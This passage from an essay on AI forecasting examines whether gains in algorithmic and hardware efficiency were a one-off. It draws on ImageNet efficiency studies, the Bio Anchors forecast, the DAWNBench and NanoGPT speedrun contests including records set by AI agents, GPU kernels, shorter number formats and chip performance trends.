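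These results favour the view that the 2012 gain was one of a series across AI as a whole, since large gains came in translation and games several years after the first ones in vision. But Hernandez and Brown measured only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where researchers agreed there had been a lot of progress. The same methods might have produced much smaller gains on tasks where there had been little progress.

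### Was AlexNet a wasteful baseline?

A commenter on the forum LessWrong compares the measurement to starting with an uncompressed image and compressing it further each year with a different program. The analyst then presents the shrinking file as a general improvement in software, even though better programs were available from the start. The commenter argues that known techniques for sparsity (using fewer connections in a network) could already have produced the savings, and that reducing the number of operations does not reduce the time taken by as much.

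If the comparison is fair, most of the 44-fold gain was slack. One way to test this is to ask which savings used ideas that researchers already had in 2012. The sizes of the savings below follow from figures given by Hernandez and Brown, who warn that such savings can combine unpredictably.

| Source of the saving | Available in 2012? | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping AlexNet's training at pass 62 | Yes | 1.5-fold |
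| Lowering the learning rate gradually | Yes | Often 2- to 4-fold for later networks |
| Sparser layers | The general idea, but not a design that worked well | At least 4.3-fold |
| Batch normalisation and residual connections | Batch normalisation, no; residual connections, only in early forms | About 5.8-fold |
| Automated search for designs | Not at a practical cost | 1.8-fold |

Stopping early and changing the learning rate are slack in the strict sense, but their effect on AlexNet itself is probably smaller than the table suggests. A gradual schedule mainly speeds up the early part of training. Later networks pass AlexNet's accuracy during that part, whereas AlexNet reached it only at the end of its run. The table's rows also overlap, because GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain, which serves as the estimate for sparsity, already includes any gain from its better schedule.

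Sparsity is the most disputed item. The idea that a network could do without most of its connections was older than 2012, but researchers still had to work out which connections to remove and how to do so without slowing the chip down. In 2014, GoogLeNet's designers wondered whether there was "any hope" of exploiting sparsity on hardware that worked best with dense tables of numbers. GoogLeNet and ShuffleNet were answers to this problem, so at least part of their saving came from new knowledge.

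Batch normalisation is the clearest case of a later discovery. It rescales the numbers that pass between layers to keep them in a steady range. Its inventors published it in 2015 and reported that it cut the operations needed to match an earlier network by a factor of 14. Hernandez and Brown could not get ShuffleNet to learn at all without it, though they suspect that more careful starting values would have helped. Residual connections, which let signals skip over layers, also became popular in 2015. Researchers had tried similar shortcuts in the 1980s but could not make much use of them with the computers of the time.

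If the sceptic is right that all of the saving from sparsity was available in 2012, removing that 4.3-fold gain and the 1.5-fold gain from stopping early leaves a gain of about sevenfold, or a doubling every 30 months. This is a serious reduction and would put progress from new ideas somewhat behind Moore's law, but it is still well above the level that Hernandez and Brown would call a slowdown. The true gain is probably larger, because this calculation leaves out the contribution of new knowledge to making sparsity work.

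AlexNet was in some respects a strong baseline, which makes the measured gain smaller. Its size was already the best for its design at this level of accuracy, and its designers had tuned it for that level, while later networks were designed for higher accuracy. The copy of AlexNet also started from better initial values than the original. However, the count leaves out the compute spent on the automated search for EfficientNet's design and includes only its final training run, which makes the measured gain larger.

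The commenter's point about time is correct, but it concerns hardware efficiency. A sparse network can need few operations and still run slowly if it leaves much of the chip idle. Results in contests such as DAWNBench, which reward fast and cheap training, reflect both the number of operations and how efficiently the hardware runs them.

### A second estimate, from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected the accuracy, training compute, number of training images and year of publication for more than a hundred ImageNet networks, without retraining any of them. They fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the other three variables, and used it to estimate how much less compute networks needed to reach the same accuracy with each later year of publication.

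The formula multiplies two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. One depends on effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for how well the algorithms of the day used it, and the other on effective data. The logarithm of effective compute rises by 0.159 for each year after 2012 and by 0.154 for each unit of log compute. A year of better algorithms therefore has about the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8, so the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data and report an average halving time of nine months.

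The re-analysis gives an uncertainty range of 3.55 to 25.4 months for efficiency to double. Over seven years, that is a tenfold gain at the slow end, about 670-fold at the central estimate and 13-million-fold at the fast end. The 16-month figure lies well inside the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary. The re-analysis therefore supports the claim that algorithms improved substantially, but leaves the pace very uncertain.

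Erdil and Besiroglu's study also cannot show whether the gains came early, because it assumes a constant yearly rate. They had too few networks from the early years to estimate each year separately, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant. They attribute 65 per cent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to algorithms, but only 34 per cent of the improvement from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, a much later and larger network. Because the yearly rate is held constant, the lower share mainly reflects faster growth in compute and data, and is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed.

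### Why the chosen accuracy changes the answer

Erdil and Besiroglu criticise the fixed-target method because its result depends on the target chosen. An old design can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute but may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so a new design seems to save little on easy targets and far more on hard ones. They used their formula to calculate a halving time for each of several targets, this time counting only a network's single best guess. AlexNet scores about 63 per cent by that measure.

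| Target accuracy | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 7.7 |
| 70 per cent | 7.5 |
| 80 per cent | 6.7 |
| 84 per cent | 5.4 |
| 88 per cent | 0.7 |

The halving time varies about tenfold across these targets, but almost all of the variation comes from the last one. Between 60 and 84 per cent, it falls by less than a third. The extreme value at 88 per cent probably reflects the formula more than the research. With the fitted parameters, a 2012 network trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images could never exceed about 86 per cent, however much compute it used. Any network that does reach 88 per cent would therefore show an infinite saving over it, so a halving time near that limit has little meaning.

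At 60 per cent accuracy, close to AlexNet's own level, the formula gives a halving time of less than eight months, less than half the 16 months measured directly. The choice of target therefore cannot explain the whole difference between nine months and 16. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that retrained networks also benefit from modern software, which could hide some progress. This explanation is weak because Hernandez and Brown count operations, and faster software changes only how long each operation takes. The difference may come from the methods, given the wide uncertainty range.

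Some gains also depend on scale. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. As Erdil and Besiroglu recount, he cut its error rate by more than half without using more compute or data, so later ideas would have helped even at the scale of 1989. But when he replaced the network with a miniature vision Transformer that used the same compute, it performed poorly. A design that saves a lot of compute in large training runs can therefore be worthless in small ones, and a test at AlexNet's level will not measure those savings.

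### A forecast that assumed slower progress

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used the 16-month figure in Bio Anchors, a widely read forecast of when someone could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She compared the compute such a model might need, based partly on the human brain, with the compute that developers could buy, and assumed that better algorithms would reduce the requirement over time.

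Cotra expected algorithms to improve more slowly than they had on ImageNet. Scott Alexander, who reviewed her forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes her reasons in full:

- ImageNet and the other tasks with good data were narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could optimise directly.
- Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so researchers could make one cheaper only indirectly, through work on substitutes such as image classifiers and language models.
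- Such a model might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and the control of movement.

She also considered an older survey of six fields by Katja Grace, which Christiano read as consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She did not cite a one-time gain after 2012 among her reasons, or argue that the ImageNet figures came from an unusual period or that AlexNet had been a wasteful starting point.

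However, she assumed that further improvement was limited. Depending on the hypothesis about how much compute would be required, she assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, up to a total further reduction of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. At those rates, the reductions would end between about 2040 and 2053. This is closer to the declining-series reading than the one-off reading, because it limits future gains without discounting past ones.

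Cotra said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and that readers might reasonably prefer other numbers. This part turned out to matter most. According to Alexander, she assumed that efficiency would grow by about 30 per cent a year, but the growth was about 200 per cent a year according to later data. Over five years, the first rate gives about a fourfold gain and the second a 243-fold gain. Her forecasts for spending and for the price of compute were much more accurate.

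Alexander takes these comparisons from John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its estimated date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030. That date is a forecast, but the error in the growth rate does not depend on whether the forecast proves right.

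Cotra's caution explains less than a third of that error. The unadjusted ImageNet rate of 68 per cent a year gives a 13-fold gain over five years, which is also far too low. Alexander blames the choice of task. He argues that matching AlexNet was easy while improving the best models is hard, and that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations support this only in part, since they show little difference between targets except near the limit of what the older networks could reach.

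The change of field may matter more. The new figure comes largely from language models, for which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of between six and eight months. The paper from which Cotra took the 16-month figure also contained evidence that progress could be faster. It reported a 61-fold gain in translation, or almost fourfold a year, and Hernandez and Brown wrote that the ImageNet trend probably understated progress on the most ambitious systems. But the translation figure came from comparing two systems, which would have been weak support for a forecast running to 2100.

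The outcome is evidence against lowering forecasts for AI as a whole on the grounds that the early gains were a one-off. A forecaster who assumed for that reason that progress would be slower than the 16-month halving time would have underestimated it, as Cotra did for a different reason. The outcome does not show that image classification kept improving at the same rate, because the faster progress came in a younger field, which is consistent with Christiano's argument from neglect.

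Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data than she did. He also objected that she used single, fixed rates instead of ranges that could change over time. A forecast using such a range, which for image classifiers alone runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, would have given much more weight to early dates.

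David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a related weakness in the starting level of Cotra's forecast, in a response to the review that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Schneider-Joseph observed that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. An estimate made this way would have been the same whether algorithms had improved 44-fold since 2012 or not at all.

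## Contests that reward fast and cheap training

Contests in fast training repeat on a small scale what may have happened to the whole field around 2012. People already know how to do a task, and then someone starts scoring how long it takes or how much it costs. Each contest has a known starting date and a public list of records, often with code. The records show how much faster or cheaper training gets once people work on it, how soon the gains shrink, and how many of them needed a new idea.

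### DAWNBench, 2017 to 2020

In late 2017, the research group Stanford DAWN opened DAWNBench, a contest in training image classifiers. Entrants had to reach 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, again counting a network's five best guesses. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) explains that earlier comparisons mostly measured how fast a machine processed images, which rewards shortcuts that make the finished network less accurate. DAWNBench instead ranked entries by the total time to reach the target and, separately, by the cost of renting the machines. Entrants could choose any chips, software and network design.

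Hernandez and Brown report that the cost of training fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, points out that another of the first entries cost only $1,113, which would make the fall 88-fold. The smaller figure is fairer, because a series of records should start from the cheapest entry. That is still far more than the tenfold fall in operations that Hernandez and Brown found over four years at almost the same accuracy. Most of the saving must therefore have come from newer chips, better use of them and lower rental prices.

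The standings in Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* for April 2018, together with Stanford DAWN's final list, show when the cost fell.

| Date | Lowest cost | Gain since the previous row | Doublings per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | $1,113 | | |
| January 2018 | $358 | 3.1-fold | 0.5 |
| April 2018 | $49 | 7.3-fold | 1.0 |
| September 2018 | $12.60 | 3.9-fold | 0.4 |
| March 2020 | $7.43 | 1.7-fold | 0.04 |

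More than half of the doublings between January and April came with Google's first entry, which used the company's own neural-network chip, the TPU, and cost $82. The next gains were smaller. According to *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018), Google trained the same network on the same hardware 1.4 times faster by moving to a newer version of its software. A network design Google had found by automated search gave a further 1.19-fold improvement. By September, Google had cut the cost of training ResNet-50 on its rented chips from $59 to $12.60. The standings do not show how much of that cut came from better software rather than lower prices.

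### From ten days to 18 minutes

Training time fell even further than cost. Dorner compares a first entry that took 10 days and 4 hours with one from September 2018 that took 18 minutes. The later entry was 808 times faster and cost less than a ninth as much. It came from fast.ai, a small non-profit research lab, and a partner at the US Department of Defense. In April of that year, fast.ai had trained the network in just under three hours on one machine with eight GPUs, about 82 times faster than the first entry. Using 16 such machines, with some further refinements, made training another ten times faster. About a third of the doublings in speed therefore came mainly from using more machines, which shortens training without reducing the amount of computation.

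Much of the rest came from methods that others had already published. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, describes how his group at fast.ai tried a technique from Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory that slowly raises the learning rate to unusually high values during training. Smith had reported that networks could train five to ten times faster this way, but no academic venue had accepted his paper and no major software library included the method. A student implemented it within a day of discussing it in class. The group then reached the target on CIFAR-10, a smaller image set also used in DAWNBench, in about 15 minutes, while the leading entry needed over an hour.

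Smith's technique did not reach the required accuracy on ImageNet, so the group trained on small images at first and enlarged them as training went on. Researchers had used variants of this idea for other image tasks, but Howard knew of nobody who had applied it to classification. The group also used low-precision arithmetic, following a published demonstration by the chip maker NVIDIA.

*Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018) lists six main methods behind the 18-minute run, four of them from other organisations. The two from fast.ai were the gradual increase in image size and a change to how the network handled rectangular photographs. Programmers had been testing networks on a square cut from the middle of each photograph, which Howard calls "really dumb". Using the whole rectangle cut the time to reach the target by 23 per cent. This change needed no new theory, and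 the network was still an ordinary ResNet-50.

This looks like slack, although Petrik says that the first entries were reasonably well optimised and ran on state-of-the-art hardware. The claim about hardware is doubtful. The cheapest first entry ran on K80 chips, and Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) cites the move from a K80 to a newer P100 as an example of simply running the same operations faster. *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*, a presentation on the fast.ai project, lists 13 days on a Stanford machine in October and 21 hours on a better one in December. One entrant with good equipment thus achieved a 15-fold speedup within about two months.

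### What was left after the first year

The contest left room for further efficiency gains. In June 2018, Stanford DAWN found that the ImageNet entries on GPUs still ran at as little as a tenth of their chips' peak speed. Coleman and colleagues later found that entries spread over many machines could spend more than half their time exchanging results between machines.

In May 2019, Huawei trained the network in 2 minutes 43 seconds, nearly seven times faster than fast.ai, using the same number and type of GPU but a faster connection between machines. The next record, ten months later, was only five seconds faster. On CIFAR-10, training time fell 52-fold in the first six months or so, to just under three minutes, and then another 17-fold by December 2019, to ten seconds. The monthly rate of improvement in the second period was about a quarter of the rate in the first.

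The records in the cost table fell more slowly partly because people put less effort into breaking them. Stanford DAWN and other organisations had started a larger contest, MLPerf, whose first round ended in December 2018. Engineers who wanted publicity for their speed records then had less reason to enter DAWNBench, and Stanford DAWN stopped accepting entries to it in March 2020 to concentrate on MLPerf. The table therefore doesn't show how hard it would have been to lower the records further.

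### The NanoGPT speedrun, 2024 to 2026

The NanoGPT speedrun is a similar, ongoing contest for language models. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants train a model on eight H100s, a type of NVIDIA GPU, until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A loss of 3.28 means the model typically gives that token a probability of about 1 in 27.

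The target is the loss reached by a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Andrej Karpathy's code could train that copy in 45 minutes. Contestants may change almost anything except the text and its order. Results vary by chance, so contestants must run their program enough times to show that its average loss meets the target.

| Date | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
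| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, newer way of encoding word positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model's numbers |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Several updates to the network's design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 | A software tool that lets the model skip unneeded comparisons between words |
| January 2025 | 2.9 | Smaller batches of text, after many minor changes |
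| About October 2025 | 2.3 | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Many small changes |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | An adjustable gate in part of the network |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Changes by an AI system |

Jordan's list covers the records up to January 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The March 2026 figure comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the May figure from djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). In June, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds by a system from the AI developer Recursive.

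### Do the gains shrink?

Dividing the two years up to May 2026 into three periods of about eight months gives the following gains.

| Period | Time at start and end | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.93 minutes | 15-fold | 3.9 |
| January to about October 2025 | 3.00 to 2.33 minutes | 1.3-fold | 0.4 |
| About October 2025 to May 2026 | 2.33 to 1.35 minutes | 1.7-fold | 0.8 |

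The second period starts at 3.00 minutes because Jordan changed the timing rules and re-timed the January record. Gains fell by about 90% from the first period to the second, then doubled in the third. This resembles the one-off path, a steep clean-up followed by slower gains. In a steadily declining series, the third period would have had the smallest gain.

Progress was uneven even within the first period. Nobody set a record between early June and early October 2024, but the time then fell from 31.4 to 4.7 minutes in seven weeks. The months without a record reflect a lack of competitors more than a lack of ideas. A forecaster in September 2024 would have seen one modest gain and no sign of the drop that followed.

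Gains per record have fallen much more than gains per month. The first 20 improvements on Karpathy's code raised speed by nearly 15 per cent each on average, whereas the 56 records from February 2025 to March 2026 raised it by about 1.3 per cent each. In May 2026, djdumpling and two classmates at Yale tried dozens of changes that failed before finding one that saved 0.6 seconds, or 0.7 per cent. Each doubling of speed now takes many more records and so probably more work, although nobody has counted the contestants' hours.

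To find out where the ideas came from, a METR researcher, with the help of an AI coding assistant, classified 77 records that together made training 31 times faster. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of existing work for a threefold gain, and new inventions for a 1.6-fold gain, and these factors multiply. If the classification of individual records is right, a little over half of the doublings in speed came from ready-made ideas, and more than four-fifths came from ready-made or adapted ones.

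The first 20 records mostly brought an old design up to date with current research, and only one was an invention. After January 2025, inventions made up a third of the records. We would expect this if the efficiency gain was a one-off, because once contestants have made the neglected improvements, they need new ideas and progress is slower.

The starting date affects the measured rate here too. The contest's 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. But METR cites two estimates that start from the original GPT-2 of 2019, and in both, the number of operations needed for a given result fell only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. The contest measures time rather than operations, but much of the difference arises because Karpathy's code left out years of published improvements. Contestants added these in a few months, which made progress look much faster than the research behind them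 had been.

### AI agents in the speedrun

AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out work, have also tried to improve the records. In 2025, researchers gave agents 19 tasks. In each, the agent started with the code from one record and had to find the next improvement. Without hints, the agents recovered at most a fifth of the speed-up that people had achieved.

By April 2026, the official list credited four records to agents, each jointly with a human contributor. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate changes, but says they look much like recent human records. One agent, Station, discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a mistake that people had missed for months. This is a clear case of slack in a program that dozens of contestants had already examined. METR also warns that agents may have seen relevant ideas in their training data,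 and that nobody has published how many failed attempts or how much human guidance the four records took.

Agents have since done better. Recursive's system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. This 3 per cent saving was more than twice the average saving from the preceding year's records. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents work largely on their own through about 10,000 training runs on a separate track for optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's numbers. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they struggled to think of new methods and needed human records to keep improving.

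If this pattern holds, agents will find the easy improvements faster than people do. The large early gains on new tasks would then come sooner, perhaps within days, and later progress would depend even more on who can invent new methods. It would also become harder to compare the effort behind records set at different times. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by agents based on 18 models. Some runs lasted eight days on eight GPUs, and few human contestants could try as many variations.

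### Do the methods work outside the contest?

A record can improve because contestants exploit the rules. One software setting saved the NanoGPT contestants about three seconds of training but added some 25 minutes of preparation that the clock did not count, and Jordan banned the setting. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* criticises the speedrun for this kind of gaming and for missing gains that depend on scale.

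Contestants can also tune a program so closely to one target that it does poorly at anything else. Coleman and colleagues tested for this by collecting 2,864 new photographs. The DAWNBench networks got between 91.3 and 92.6 per cent of them right, compared with 92.2 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50, so fast training had done little harm to accuracy. But some entries were unreliable. When the researchers repeated one of fast.ai's runs five times, it reached the target only three times. A user would have to repeat the failed runs, and the record time doesn't include that extra training.

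A more serious problem is that the speedrun's model is small, with 124 million adjustable numbers, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Jordan accepts that some of the methods, including a limit on the model's raw scores that produced one of the records, probably will not work for larger models. In the one larger test he offers, the program of 18 October 2024 trained a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers to the level of the largest GPT-2 for $233, against $576 with Karpathy's code. That is a 2.5-fold saving, whereas the two records set on that date were 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than Karpathy's code on the small model. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different measures of quality, but most of the gain remained when the model was twelve times larger.

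Some methods have spread beyond the speedrun. METR notes that the developers of two large language models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon. Karpathy has used many of the speedrun's methods in nanochat, his own training program. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he estimates that nanochat can train a model to match GPT-2 for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. He calculates that the cost has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, though this includes the effect of cheaper and faster chips.

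### Do new contests make a recurring series?

New contests keep producing large gains. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest to train models that make predictions from tables of data. Training time on a single GPU fell from 74 minutes to 55 seconds, an 81-fold gain. Time or cost has fallen at least 15-fold in this contest, DAWNBench and the NanoGPT speedrun. In the two of these three contests with dated records, most of the drop came soon after scoring began.

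These gains support part of the case that the 2012 gain was one of a series. A change of attitude can evidently produce gains more than once, because researchers keep writing programs that work but waste computing. The NanoGPT contest began twelve years after AlexNet, when researchers already cared a great deal about efficiency, and contestants still found a 15-fold gain in eight months.

Many of the early records applied methods that leading laboratories already used, so those laboratories gained little from them, and the field as a whole did not become 15 times more efficient. A forecast of the cost of the most advanced models should count only the improvements that were new to everyone. In METR's classification, those are the 1.6-fold gain from inventions and perhaps part of the threefold gain from adaptations. Adding up the full gains from every new contest would count the same methods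 again each time someone applied them to another neglected program.

Contests are also a biased sample. People start one when they suspect a program is slow, and a contest that produced only small gains would attract little attention. The organisers also choose the starting code, and a less efficient starting point gives a larger gain.

The history of Muon, a training method, shows how contests might still add to a recurring series of efficiency gains. Jordan worked out many of its details while trying to train CIFAR-10 classifiers as fast as possible, then used it in the NanoGPT speedrun. Developers of much larger models later adopted it. Jordan estimates that Muon needs about a third less training text than Adam, the usual method, to reach the same result. That is a real advance on common practice, but it amounts to about 0.6 of a doubling in efficiency, compared with 3.9 doublings in the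 speedrun's first eight months.

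## Specialised code, number formats and AI chips

The speed contests run on chips and low-level code that companies design for neural networks. Chip makers sold neither in 2012. Brian Chau argued in 2023 that moving to such hardware and code was a one-time gain for machine learning.

### The power plant and the flashlight

Programmers write code in languages that people can read, and programs such as compilers translate it into instructions for the chip. Chau believes that this translation often produces orders of magnitude more instructions than a person would write by hand. He compares it to using a nuclear power plant's entire output to run an enormous flashlight, then shining it on solar panels to supply the public with electricity. Engineers can remove this inefficiency only once.

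Chau dated this change to the early and middle 2010s. NVIDIA released cuDNN, its library of code for neural networks, in 2014, and Google announced its TPU chip in 2016. Chau concluded that by 2023 work on such code "has exhausted its low-hanging fruit". He thought an expert's code might still run slightly faster than a junior engineer's, but that this difference was tiny next to the gap between the junior engineer's code and an automatic translator's. He also expected the other sources of progress in machine learning to level off within ten years.

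The specialised code consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) describes a fast kernel that copies small blocks of the two matrices, called tiles, from the GPU's main memory into much faster memory on the chip. While the arithmetic units multiply one pair of tiles, the kernel fetches the next pair, so the units are never idle.

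Such code is hard to write. Convolution, the main operation in image classifiers like AlexNet, has eleven settings, and a kernel that is fast for some combinations can be slow for others. Engineers also have to retune their kernels for every new chip design.

Chau saw that the kernel for a new operation starts out slow, which encourages researchers to keep using operations that already have fast kernels. But this also limits his argument, because new operations and new chips keep creating room for optimisation.

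### What Chau's readers objected to

One reader found no argument in the essay, including in Chau's hardware data, for the claim that the easy gains were gone. Chau had cited a comparison in which industrial GPUs improved most with the chips of 2016 and 2017, while consumer GPUs improved most with the newest chip, from 2019. The reader pointed out that the comparison had only four data points, and that they showed improvement slowing for industrial GPUs and speeding up for consumer ones. The reader thought a study by Epoch AI was better evidence, since it found that operations per dollar had doubled every two or three years for nearly two decades.

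Another reader disputed that compilers were wasteful, writing that by 2023 a senior engineer could improve on them only modestly, and only by spending a lot of time on a critical piece of code. The reader also recalled that even early versions of cuDNN, in about 2015, reached more than 90 per cent of a chip's maximum speed on some image networks.

If that recollection is right, it supports Chau's view. Code that runs at 90 per cent of a chip's peak can become at most 1.11 times faster on that chip unless the arithmetic changes, so the easy gains for those networks would have run out.

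### How fast the kernels of 2015 were

Tests from the time do not confirm the recollection about cuDNN itself. Chetlur and colleagues measured the first version at 23 to 35 per cent of peak on one NVIDIA chip and 30 to 51 per cent on a newer one. They also report 86 per cent of "maximum performance" for small batches of images on the older chip, but they must mean cuDNN's own best speed, because it never exceeded 35 per cent of peak there. A few months later, Lavin (*maxDNN*, 2015) measured a newer version at 32 to 58 per cent of peak on AlexNet's layers and 74 per cent on one layer of another network. Later versions may have done better.

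However, Lavin's own kernel reached 93 to 96 per cent on AlexNet. He wrote it in assembly language, which specifies the chip's individual instructions, because he doubted that NVIDIA's standard tools could take a kernel past 80 per cent. His code ran 1.6 to 2.9 times faster than cuDNN. He tested only the forward pass through the network, though he expected the method to work for the rest of training. Within three years of AlexNet, then, engineers had removed nearly all the inefficiency in this operation on this chip.

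The gain was much smaller than the flashlight comparison suggests. Adding cuDNN to Caffe, a popular program for training image classifiers, made it 36 per cent faster. Combined with Lavin's speed-up, that gives a gain of roughly two- to fourfold, compared with 20- to 73-fold for the earlier move from CPUs to GPUs. Low-level code for neural networks existed before NVIDIA released cuDNN, and in some tests cuDNN was slower than kernels by Alex Krizhevsky, who had trained AlexNet. The main benefit of cuDNN was that researchers no longer had to rewrite such code for each new chip.

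A kernel running near the chip's peak speed need not be the fastest way to get the result. Chetlur and colleagues note that the fast Fourier transform can compute convolutions with far fewer operations, though it needs extra memory. A kernel that uses half the chip's capacity but does a third of the arithmetic finishes before one that uses 95 per cent of capacity and does all of it. The limit Chau describes therefore applies to operations per second, not to algorithmic efficiency.

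### Matrix units

Chip designers also kept raising the peak speed of their chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 NVIDIA chips from 2007 to 2025. In 2016, NVIDIA added circuits for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which take half the space of the usual 32-bit ones. In 2017 it added tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Each of the first tensor cores did 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle, compared with one of each for an ordinary core.

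The two changes together raised peak speed about tenfold. Halving the length of the numbers accounts for a factor of about two, and the tensor cores account for the remaining factor of about five. A comparison with NVIDIA's rival AMD gives a similar figure. In 2017, when AMD had no such units, NVIDIA's best chip was 5.1 times faster than AMD's at 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added its own matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was slightly ahead.

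A company can introduce matrix units only once, although NVIDIA has since enlarged the blocks they process. NVIDIA also made room for AI by giving up some of the chip space used for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, and that space can be reassigned only once. NVIDIA's best chips have become slower at 64-bit arithmetic since 2022, and by 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times faster at it.

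### How many times can numbers get shorter?

Using shorter numbers is a clear example of an efficiency gain with a fixed limit. A number with half as many bits takes half the memory, and the circuits that multiply it take up less of the chip, so halving the number of bits usually doubles the number of operations per second. However, shorter numbers are less precise because fewer bits can represent fewer distinct values.

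| Bits per number | Distinct values, at most | Speed relative to 32 bits, if each halving doubles it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 1 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2 |
| 8 | 256 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 |

NVIDIA's data-centre chips went from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic in eight years, reaching built-in 4-bit support in 2024. Those three halvings gave an eightfold gain. Only two more are possible, from 4 bits to 1, and they would give at most another fourfold gain, if they can be achieved at all. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter, because of physical limits and because very short numbers are less useful.

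NVIDIA's B300, from 2025, is about 3.1 times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, more than the doubling that shorter numbers alone would account for. The extra gain presumably comes from how NVIDIA designed the chip.

Forecasts that ignore changes in number format can be badly wrong. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, refers to a thousandfold rise in the speed of AI chips over eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on a 2016 chip to 20,000 trillion on a 2024 chip. But the 2016 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the 2024 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity support, a feature that doubles peak speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero.

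| Source of the gain, 2016 to 2024 | Size | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From 16 bits to 4 | 4-fold | 2 |
| Skipping zeros | 2-fold | 1 |
| Tensor cores, roughly | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| Everything else | 26-fold | 4.7 |
| Total | 1,050-fold | 10 |

Slightly more than half of the doublings therefore came from changes that designers could make only once or a few more times. The remaining 26-fold gain is still about 50 per cent a year, but part of it came from bigger chips that cost more and use more power, so operations per dollar are a better measure.

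### Operations per dollar

The available estimates do not show operations per dollar growing quickly for a few years after about 2014 and more slowly since, as would be expected if the shift to AI hardware had produced a one-off gain.

| Estimate | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier study, the most powerful GPUs | 26 per cent | 2.95 years |
| Epoch AI's earlier study, GPUs common in machine learning | 40 per cent | 2.07 years |
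| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit arithmetic, 2007 to 2025 | 31 per cent | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit arithmetic, 2007 to 2025 | 41 per cent | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI's newer study, AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 | 49 per cent | 1.7 years |

The newest estimate is the most useful here because Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the length of its numbers in bits, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits shows no gain. The main NVIDIA chips in the data also had tensor cores from the start, so the introduction of tensor cores cannot explain the growth.

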